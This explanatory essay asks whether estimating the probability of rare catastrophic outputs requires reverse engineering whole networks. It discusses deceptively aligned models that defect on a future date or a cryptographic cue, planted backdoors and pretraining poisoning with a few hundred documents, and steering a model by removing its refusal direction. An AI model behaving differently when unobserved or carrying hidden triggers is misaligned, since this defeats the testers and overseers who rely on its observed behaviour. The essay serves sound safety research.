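# Does estimating the probability of rare outputs require modeling every mechanism in a neural network?

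## What does the argument say?

Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model will produce an output that is too rare to find by random sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when its inputs are drawn from a precisely specified distribution. The paper came out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on the theory of AI alignment, or how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. ARC hopes to estimate these probabilities by analyzing the network's internals. One objection is that this would require reverse engineering the whole network, because rare outputs may come from parts that do nothing on ordinary inputs, so an estimator would have to account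 for every part.

### The quantity to estimate

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers called activations. To get the next layer's activations, the network multiplies the current ones by learned weights and then applies a simple nonlinear operation, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post from the Alignment Research Center, writes the input as x₀ and each later layer as xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ). The whole network M is this chain of functions, and M(x) is its output for input x.

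Suppose M is an engineering assistant, x is the description of a project, and M(x) is the action that the assistant recommends. To turn a worry about the assistant into a number, one needs an input distribution D, which gives each possible project description a probability, and a test C, which returns 1 if the recommended action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The target is then

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

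This is the tail probability, which depends on both the network and the distribution of inputs. The same assistant can have a negligible tail probability over routine requests and a large one over an attacker's requests.

ARC's post assumes that C is reliable but takes too much computation to run on everything the assistant recommends once it is in use. Otherwise, a developer could use C to block the bad outputs. The default candidate for C is a weaker, trusted AI system with plenty of time to examine each action. C is then also a neural network, and joining M and C end to end makes one larger network whose last layer is a single 0 or 1. A model that picks its words partly at random also fits this scheme if the random bits are treated as part of the input, as Hilton suggests in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025). Hilton also separates the difficulty of defining a catastrophe from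 what he regards as the formal core, which is to calculate the probability of an already defined event.

### Why sampling fails

Drawing inputs from D, running the network and counting events is the obvious procedure, but it cannot reliably distinguish between very small probabilities. In 10,000 runs, an event with a probability of one in 100,000 will fail to appear about 90% of the time, since (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 0.905. An event with a probability of one in a trillion will fail to appear 99.999999% of the time. In most cases, neither event appears, although their probabilities differ by a factor of ten million. Seeing no events in 10,000 runs excludes tail probabilities above about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but gives very little information about probabilities below that level.

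More runs reduce the error, but rarer events need more of them. With N runs and a true probability p, the typical relative error of the count is about 1/√(Np), so getting within 10% takes around 100/p runs. That is ten million runs for the one-in-100,000 event and a hundred trillion for the one-in-a-trillion event.

Knowledge of a network's structure can sometimes get around this. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which C returns 1 only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The tail probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find such an output, but someone who knows the three conditions can measure each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. This estimate is correct only if C cannot return 1 in any other way. If an unnoticed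 mechanism also produced a 1 with a probability of one in a billion, the true probability would be about a billion times the estimate.

### Why anyone wants the number

Hilton argues that events this rare matter because they may not stay rare. A tiny probability can become a large one when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it received in testing. His example is a model that infers the year on every input. If the year is before 2032, it behaves exactly as its developers want. From 2032 on, it does something completely different. Researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it is malign but pretends to be benign. Testers would catch this model only if they could convincingly simulate 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies between forged newspaper articles.

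A tail estimator, which is any procedure for estimating a tail probability, could make the testers' task easier. They would need only a distribution that includes some input that convinces the model, rather than the particular input itself. For example, a tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 can randomize the name and other uncertain details, then use the estimator to estimate the probability of the harmful branch over all the resulting documents. Developers could then lower the estimate by training the model, which is the plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

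For this purpose, the estimate can be fairly rough. According to ARC's 2024 post, catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system will not take one by accident, while a deceptive system will sometimes take one on purpose. An estimator would be useful even if it could only tell these two cases apart.

### Pathways and reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks work internally. Its ambitious aim is to reverse engineer them, which means working out what their parts compute and how those parts combine. The slides *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* quote the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A compiled program is a long sequence of machine instructions, usually without the programmer's names and comments, but a patient engineer can still work out which part sorts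 a list and which checks a password. In a network, the weights take the place of the instructions.

Nobody has come close to doing this for a large model. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) points out that nobody can analyze how the language model GPT-5.6 works and predict how often it will solve random math problems, although anyone can measure that rate by testing it.

Pathways are the parts of a network that matter for a tail probability. A pathway, or mechanism, is a part of the network's computation that helps produce an output when active. In Hilton's example, the units that detect dates, the comparison with 2032 and the branch that follows it form a pathway to the harmful output. A pathway is rarely used if, on nearly all inputs from D, it is inactive or doesn't affect the output. The check for 2032 may well run on every input, but it would still be part of a rarely used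 pathway because it doesn't affect the output until the cue appears.

### The argument in four steps

1. Rare outputs often come from pathways that typical inputs do not use.
2. An accurate estimate of a tail probability must include every pathway that could contribute to it.
3. Typical behavior does not show which pathways these are, so the estimator must model all the pathways in the network.
4. Modeling all the pathways in a network is full reverse engineering.

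If all four hold, low-probability estimation can't avoid reverse engineering. It takes at least as much work, and it won't be possible until somebody can reverse engineer a whole network.

The first premise is an empirical claim about what training puts into networks, and the word "often" allows for rare outputs with ordinary causes. Simple mathematics supports the demand for completeness in step 2. Suppose that k pathways can lead to the output, and let Aᵢ be the event that pathway i produces it. The tail probability is the probability that at least one of these events occurs, so it lies between the largest P(Aᵢ) and the sum of them all. An estimate that leaves out the pathway with the largest share can therefore be too low by any factor, however carefully it treats the rest. A pathway that matters on one input in a billion barely changes the model's average test score, yet it may account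 for the entire tail probability.

Step 3 moves from "every pathway that contributes" to "every pathway". On ordinary runs the 2032 branch adds nothing to the output, and neither do any number of idle but harmless parts. If nothing in the model's typical behavior distinguishes the dangerous idle part from the harmless ones, estimating the probability requires examining them all. The last step depends partly on what "reverse engineering" means, since assigning a pathway a probability might not require understanding it as an engineer would. Someone who accepts step 4 thinks that a model of every pathway, good enough to yield accurate probabilities, would already contain what the reverse engineer was looking for.

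The conclusion has a strong and a weak reading, and different evidence bears on each. On the strong reading, no estimator gets a tail probability right, for any network or event, without modeling every mechanism in the network. A single method that reliably produced accurate estimates while ignoring some mechanisms would refute this. On the weak reading, an estimator that skips some mechanisms may well be accurate, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed, because a skipped mechanism could be the one that matters.

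A successful experiment does not settle the weak reading, because checking an estimate's accuracy requires the true value, which usually has to be found by drawing an enormous number of samples. Hilton explains that he and Wu ran each of their small language models about a billion times to establish the probabilities that their estimators then had to match with far less computation. This check is unavailable in the cases where people want an estimator. Refuting the weak reading would require another reason to trust an incomplete estimate, such as a proven bound on how much the omitted parts can contribute.

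### Who has raised it

The numbered form is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have published the four steps as a single argument, though several people, including some at ARC, have come close.

The argument's opening premise can be drawn from a 2024 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC warns that ordinary data will probably contain no catastrophic inputs, so a method that learns a network's features from such data may never learn the ones that matter for catastrophe. For instance, a "lethality" feature could be nearly useless for modeling typical behavior. ARC treats this as an open technical problem and does not conclude that an estimator must model everything.

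A comment under *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* comes closer to the full worry. The commenter was scared by a combination of three things: an accurate estimate requires "understanding" the input, the standard of accuracy will be very high, and the method is purely algorithmic, with no human or language model to supply flexible judgment. The commenter then described correlations that an estimator must not miss. For example, a model might plan to defect once somebody factors RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number used as a challenge in cryptography, and run N separate checks to make sure nobody is fooling it. When the factorization is genuine, all N checks pass together. An estimator that treats the checks as independent will multiply N small probabilities and get an estimate that is too low by a factor exponential in N.

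An estimator could also report a danger that does not exist. A model might make up fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never give real ones, and the estimator might not be able to tell the difference. The commenter gave the project a fairly low chance of working but did not call it impossible, since the training process that produced the "understanding" is itself purely algorithmic. In reply, ARC's side agreed that success was not that likely. Earlier in the discussion, when asked how much compute the estimator would need, ARC's side had said it wants the estimator to track only the correlations that training selected and to treat the others as random.

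David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its plans. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) includes a section, "Explaining everything", on ARC's hope of finding an explanation for whatever a network does. Matolcsi doubts that an automated search with limited resources would reach the parts where deception could hide before those resources ran out. A colleague still at ARC thought some of Matolcsi's objections amounted to calling the project incredibly daunting and ambitious, and basically agreed with them.

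Since then ARC has moved toward the argument's conclusion. In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to the organization wrote under Matolcsi's post that in a purely computational system "we explain everything", and described the goal as an exhaustive account of the structure a model has learned. A reply in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* also gives the aim as "exhaustive fine-grained understanding", but admits that ARC cannot yet achieve it even for the simplest networks. According to the reply, explaining the models in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, which all have fewer than 1,500 parameters, would be a huge milestone. The reply adds that ARC wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, but thinks the model's behavior also contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail. It would leave that detail to algorithms that resolve it more finely as they use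 more compute.

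## Do rare outputs come from pathways that typical inputs do not use?

A rare output can arise in a network in two ways. Pathways that are active on ordinary inputs may all take unusually large values at once, or a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs may become active in response to a rare cue. Only the second case fits the argument's first premise, so the premise is as strong as the evidence that networks contain such pathways and that the rare outputs people worry about depend on them.

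### Coincidences and switches

In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe detector converts each recommended action into a list of numbers and flags the action only if the list is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If each direction depends on a feature active on one input in a hundred, and the features are independent, the detector fires with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A thousand random inputs would activate each feature about ten times, so every part of this network is used, and only the coincidence of all 20 features is rare.

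Rare outputs can come from the same pathways that typical inputs use. Suppose a network produces some output whenever a certain score, the sum of many small contributions, is more than six standard deviations above its mean. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens on about one in a billion inputs. The same contributions make up the score on every input, but they are larger on these rare ones.

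Hilton's model that misbehaves from 2032 contains a switch. The simplest switch is one ReLU unit, which computes ReLU(w·x − b) from the activations x, its weights w and a threshold b. The unit outputs exactly zero when w·x is below b. If a cue appears on one input in a million, pushes w·x over the threshold, and lifts the bell-curve score to ten standard deviations, the output appears about once in a million inputs, a thousand times as often as the bell curve alone would imply. But 10,000 random inputs have a 99% chance of not containing the cue, so a researcher who plotted their scores would probably see the same bell curve with or without the switch, and an estimate extrapolated from those scores would miss the switch's effect.

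Some cases fall in between, because whether a pathway is rarely used depends on the input distribution as well as the network. Hilton also imagines three neurons that each detect one detail of a document, such as the president's name, with harm following only if all three fire. Over documents with randomized details, each neuron may fire fairly often, so harm results from the coincidence of all three firing together. Over today's documents, perhaps none ever fires.

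### Models trained to misbehave on a trigger

A backdoor is a behavior that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that standard safety training failed to remove them. They planted the backdoors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Later work studied backdoors planted during pretraining.

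Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured success using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger.

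The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The models still refused when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

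These experiments show that a network can behave normally on almost every input and still respond reliably to a rare cue. They don't show how common such responses are in models that nobody has poisoned. They also measure only behavior, and a sudden change in behavior does not have to come from a separate set of parts.

### Inside a trigger pathway

Researchers at Inria in Paris have looked for those parts in Gaperon, an open family of English-French language models. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them continue in German.

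In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the components involved. They ran a model on a text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one component's activation with its average value from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They ranked the attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, by the size of this effect. They then ranked the heads that carry the output language in ordinary text with no trigger. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the model and the language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger seems to work largely through heads that the model already uses to choose a language.

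Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model:

- **Early layers.** Attention heads across several layers gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text. No single head carries more than about 3% of the effect.
- **Middle layers.** The signal stays at that position, but probes (simple classifiers trained to tell French from English activations) classify it as English. Corrupting this one position at any layer still removes about 95% of the trigger's effect.
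- **Last layer.** One block, which also handles ordinary French, turns the signal into French words. It accounts for roughly 63% of the effect.

The early part is quite selective. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, the share of prompts on which the model preferred French fell from 98% to 12%. The middle part is harder to interpret. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as being at right angles to the model's normal representation of French, but they found that this representation is poorly defined in the same layers, so their corruption experiment is better evidence.

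The third study, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. The study found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying its effect forward and tracking the resulting language. In the strongest French run, removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

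Antoun and colleagues also imitated an auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger, by training SAEs on data without it. At layer 15, the best French detector scored 82% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. At layer 26, the best score was 17%, compared with 87% when triggered text made up about 1% of the SAE's training data. Even the good detectors would be hard for an auditor to use, because the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify them.

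In Gaperon, then, the model rarely uses the part of the pathway that recognizes the trigger and passes the signal on, but it regularly uses the part that produces French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing mechanisms or require separate ones.

### Rarely active features in ordinary models

A model can contain things it seldom uses even if nobody planted a backdoor. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE, which had about 34 million features.

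Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training data. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live features (those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens). The largest SAE had about 12 million live features. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of containing one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

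Chris Olah drew a bleaker conclusion in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The SAE had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighborhood must have at least a hundred of those. Olah inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. He suggested that these rare features could be the vast majority, and that without a breakthrough, researchers might be unable to resolve any below a certain frequency. The note is informal, and Anthropic asked readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

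More recent work suggests that the problem comes partly from the SAE itself. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE for bird photographs that learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts, because too few of the photographs showed any. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains why this happens. If a feature is active with probability ρ, averaging over inputs multiplies its training signal by ρ, so an error of the same size produces a smaller correction for a rarer feature. The paper proposes an update rule that divides by ρ to cancel this effect. This should help with features that are rare in the SAE's training data, but no rescaling can recover a feature that never fires there, and the Alignment Research Center expects that features tied to catastrophic inputs never will.

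Claude clearly stores information that it almost never needs, and it relies on that information for rare outputs such as the name of an obscure intersection. But a missing feature does not prove that the model has a separate pathway for that concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can represent a specific concept by combining broader ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City. If Claude represents its coffee shops this way, naming one depends more on ordinary features being active together than on a separate pathway. The SAE results are consistent with both explanations.

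### What gradient descent can build

The way networks are trained also gives a theoretical reason to doubt the premise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the training loss, which is the model's average error on its training examples. In the ReLU switch, let h be the unit's output and v the weight on h in the score s. On an example with loss L, the gradient for v is (∂L/∂s)·h. The gradient for w is (∂L/∂s)·v·x if the unit is active and zero if it is not. If the unit is inactive on every training example, both gradients are always zero, so training never strengthens the switch. On this view, a network should not develop many elaborate mechanisms for situations absent from its training data.

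By the same calculation, training will not remove an inactive switch either, except through weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all the weights a little at each step. This may partly explain why safety training without the trigger left the sleeper agents' backdoors in place. But real triggers are not perfectly isolated. When Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training, the backdoor slowly weakened. If triggers share weights with the mechanisms that process ordinary inputs, as they do in Gaperon, ordinary updates would disturb them.

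One way a network can acquire a rarely used pathway is from rare training examples. A pathway that matters on only a few documents still slightly affects the training loss, and 250 poisoned documents can be enough. But a pathway learned from direct examples can't be arbitrarily rare on the training distribution. In the largest poisoned run, about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens came from poisoned documents, or one in 620,000. Someone who drew a million passages of similar length from that training data would probably have found the trigger. If 250 documents were still enough in a collection a hundred times larger, the rate would be one in 62 million. Such a pathway can be far rarer on the inputs that testers happen to use.

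**Generalization** has no such limit. A model that infers dates because they help it predict ordinary text will also infer some date for a document from 2032. Training did not select for or against this behavior, which is a by-product of what the model learned from other documents.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) deliberately made language models learn secret responses as a by-product of training on other texts. They made the secret prompts and responses from random tokens and kept them out of the training data. Then they searched for texts whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from a secret pair, so that training on them moved the weights roughly as training on the secret would have. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers could detect the secret (p < 10⁻⁵⁵) when these texts made up less than 0.005% of the training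 tokens. Their test was lenient, since it counted a response token as correct if it was among the model's most likely predictions, up to the top 20. The result shows that a network can learn a response even if neither it nor its prompt was ever in the training data. But an optimizer had to search for the texts, so ordinary writing may not have such effects by accident.

The argument from gradient descent does not apply to **deliberate insertion**, because the attacker supplies examples that make the pathway affect the loss. An attacker can also make the trigger hard to find, which is a different problem for an estimator.

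Finally, a model may produce a rare output using **the same mechanisms it uses on typical inputs**. Some evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared SAE features before and after such fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that the fine-tuning amplified features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. By amplifying single features, they could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

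These features seem to predate the misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Modeling villains helps predict fiction, which would explain why gradient descent produces such features. They may do little while an assistant answers questions about spreadsheets, but they are used on the training distribution.

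A model that reasons its way to a catastrophe would fit the premise even less. Catastrophic actions are complicated, as ARC argues, and training would not build a complete planner that never affects the loss. A model that designs a weapon must therefore rely mostly on the same mechanisms it uses to design bridges. Only the decision to design the weapon would be rare. That decision might depend on a small switch, like the check for 2032. It might also follow from a series of everyday inferences: the model works out who is reading its output, predicts what they will notice, and compares two plans. Each of these steps would run many times a day in harmless settings, so typical inputs would use every pathway involved.

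### Which rare outputs fit the premise

The premise is best supported for planted triggers, and even there it covers only the recognition of the trigger and the route that its signal takes. It probably also holds for some memorized details, to the extent that models store them separately. It is false for coincidences like the one in the 20-direction example, and for any catastrophe that a model reaches entirely by ordinary reasoning. None of the experiments measures what share of a deployed model's rare outputs is of each kind, so the word "often" in the premise is still a guess.

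Gaperon and the argument from gradient descent both suggest that the harmful outputs that motivate low-probability estimation involve both rare and common pathways, with a small, rarely used part of the network redirecting large, frequently used parts. An estimator would then need to find the few connections through which a rare cue can redirect ordinary skills, rather than a whole hidden planner, though standard probes might miss those connections. If the model produces a harmful output through ordinary reasoning alone, there is no rarely used pathway to find. The estimate is not necessarily easier in that case, because it depends on how often many frequently used pathways combine in one particular way.

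## How far can an estimator get without modeling any mechanism?

One way to test the strong reading of the argument is to check estimators that model almost no mechanisms against the true values. Wu and Hilton did this with small language models, and other researchers have since tried comparable methods on much larger ones.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Given a text, each model computes a score called a logit for each of 48,262 tokens and outputs the token with the highest logit. They defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, random English words, and snippets of Python code ending in a colon, and drew each input token independently. The task was to estimate the probability that the model outputs a particular target token.

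To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. Counting how often a target token appeared in that many runs would give zero more often than not, even for the most common of these tokens.

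They tested four estimators, which use different amounts of information from inside the network.

**Gaussian Logit Difference** models no mechanism. It records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each sample and fits a Gaussian to these gaps. The estimate is roughly the probability that the Gaussian assigns to values beyond zero, where the target's logit would be the highest.

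**Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** uses only the 512 activations just before the matrix that produces the logits. It transforms them to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. In this transformed space, it finds the shortest vector that would give the target token the largest logit, then splits each sampled activation vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. QLD treats the two parts as independent, so it can combine the first part of any sample with the remainder of any other. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these in which the target token has the largest logit. Sorting makes it possible to compute this fraction without checking every pair.

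The other two methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target more common than it is under the original distribution p, and correct for the change with the identity

P(M(x) = t) = E[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1{M(x) = t}], with x drawn from q.

If q makes an input a thousand times as likely, each appearance of that input counts for a thousandth as much.

**Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** builds q from gradients, which measure how much the target's logit would change if a token in the input changed slightly. For each position i, it averages the gradient for each possible token to get that token's score sᵢ, multiplies the token's original probability by exp(sᵢ/T), and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The temperature T sets how strongly q favors high-scoring tokens. ITGIS repeats this 256 times, with 256 inputs each time,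 and updates the scores as it goes.

**Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** can also exploit combinations of tokens. It makes q(x) proportional to p(x)·exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on the whole input. Because q can't be sampled directly, MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose each change and an acceptance rule to decide whether to keep it, so that the walk samples from q. The walk is adapted from an algorithm for jailbreaking language models, or finding prompts that defeat their safety training.

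None of the four includes a description of any feature, attention head or pathway. A gradient passes through every layer, but it gives only the local slope of the output, not a description of what any part computes.

The table shows each method's typical error as a factor. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of about five. These factors come from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors, which are measured on a logarithmic scale.

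| Method | What it uses from inside the network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | Nothing | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | Nothing | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | Final activations and the last matrix | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| ITGIS | Average gradients for each input token | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| MHIS | Gradients at each step of a random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The constant guess replaces ordinary sampling, which returns too many zeros to score. Fitting a bell curve to the logits is barely better than the constant guess, but the other methods recover much information about events that would usually not appear in 65,536 ordinary samples. On the 4-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of 5 across a range in which the true probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000. More advanced sampling methods might do better. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability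 Estimation in Language Models* does not test them because the researchers were more interested in activation extrapolation, the approach behind QLD and the bell-curve fit.

Accuracy varied a lot between distributions. For prompts that teach the 4-layer model a simple pattern by example, MHIS was typically off by a factor of less than 3. For hexadecimal characters, QLD was off by a factor of about 14, hardly better than the constant guess.

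When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling. They concluded that QLD wrongly assumes the two parts of the activation are independent, an error that extra samples can't fix.

Wu adds in his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), that fitting only the final activations gives up any advantage of analyzing the network layer by layer. The team had tried carrying means and covariances through the layers, but the estimates were poor because the activations were far from bell-shaped. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) later showed that richer statistics worked better on untrained networks.

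### How good are these estimates?

The factors in the table make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the error on a logarithmic scale infinite, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's output x through the formula axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c using the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same group. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have these true values in a real application. In the same setting, they found that importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate.

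Parulekar and Liu also proposed an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a population of final activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each round until the activations produce the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so six rounds that each keep one in ten would give 10⁻⁶. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly tied with it on the 2-layer model. QLD could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

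A fit that misses a hidden pathway to the target gives too low an estimate. If such pathways had caused most of the errors, QLD should have tended to underestimate. It tended to overestimate, which suggests that, for these small models and arbitrary tokens, the bigger problem was the shape of the distribution of ordinary activations.

These tests cover only single tokens from small models, with inputs made of independent random tokens. The catastrophes ARC worries about would involve long outputs and plans. But the strong reading applies to every network and every event, so even a modest success in an artificial setting counts against it. How much it counts depends on whether estimates that are off by a factor of about five are accurate enough. They would be accurate enough for ARC's purpose of telling a benign model from a deceptive one if the two models' probabilities of catastrophe differed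 by many orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Researchers have also estimated rare events in production models, and one method uses only output probabilities. When a model picks its words at random, the same query can get different responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces some unwanted behavior. A developer might test 1,000 queries, find none with an elicitation probability above 50%, and want to know how often such queries will occur among the next 100,000. The share of queries above the threshold is a tail probability over the distribution of queries.

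The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the share of queries with scores above ψ, written S(ψ), approximately follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

once ψ is large enough. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to scores they have not observed. They support the choice of a straight line partly by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to the amount of training.

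To test it, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against much larger sets. They forecast the share of queries that would score above a threshold that no more than a tiny fraction of the test queries had reached. These forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of six or seven. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave errors of 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, they varied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instructions and forecast how often it would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average errors were 1.0 orders of magnitude for the straight line and 4.1 for the bell curve.

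The bell curve fails partly because its tail is fitted to average queries, and actual tails can be much heavier. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a language model's outputs had strongly non-Gaussian distributions, with rare outcomes more likely than under a bell curve. The ten highest scores are a better guide than the average, but they still have to come from the same tail as the events being forecast.

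Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They studied deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, with the same distribution of queries. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in a deployment were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

### Steering a model toward the rare output

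A few facts about a model's internals can make importance sampling practical for large models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed query, so the randomness comes from the model's choice of words.

Their estimator needs a version of the model that is more likely to misbehave. To make one, they average the model's activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones, then take the difference between the two averages. Partly removing this "refusal direction" from the activations makes the model refuse less often. The researchers then sample responses from the altered model, have another model judge which are harmful, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

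Sampling can also switch from the altered model back to the original partway through a response, or blend the two models' probabilities for each word. An automatic search on 10% of the queries picks one combination of settings to use for every query.

The study tested five open models on 313 harmful queries. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random responses per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The importance-sampling estimates generally matched these brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

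This is the clearest evidence against the strong reading, because Angell and colleagues did not have to explain how the model composes a harmful answer. The altered model still runs the mechanisms that do this, and the importance weights correct for sampling from it instead of the original model. One direction in the activations was enough to shift the sampling, even though nobody had described the model's many other mechanisms.

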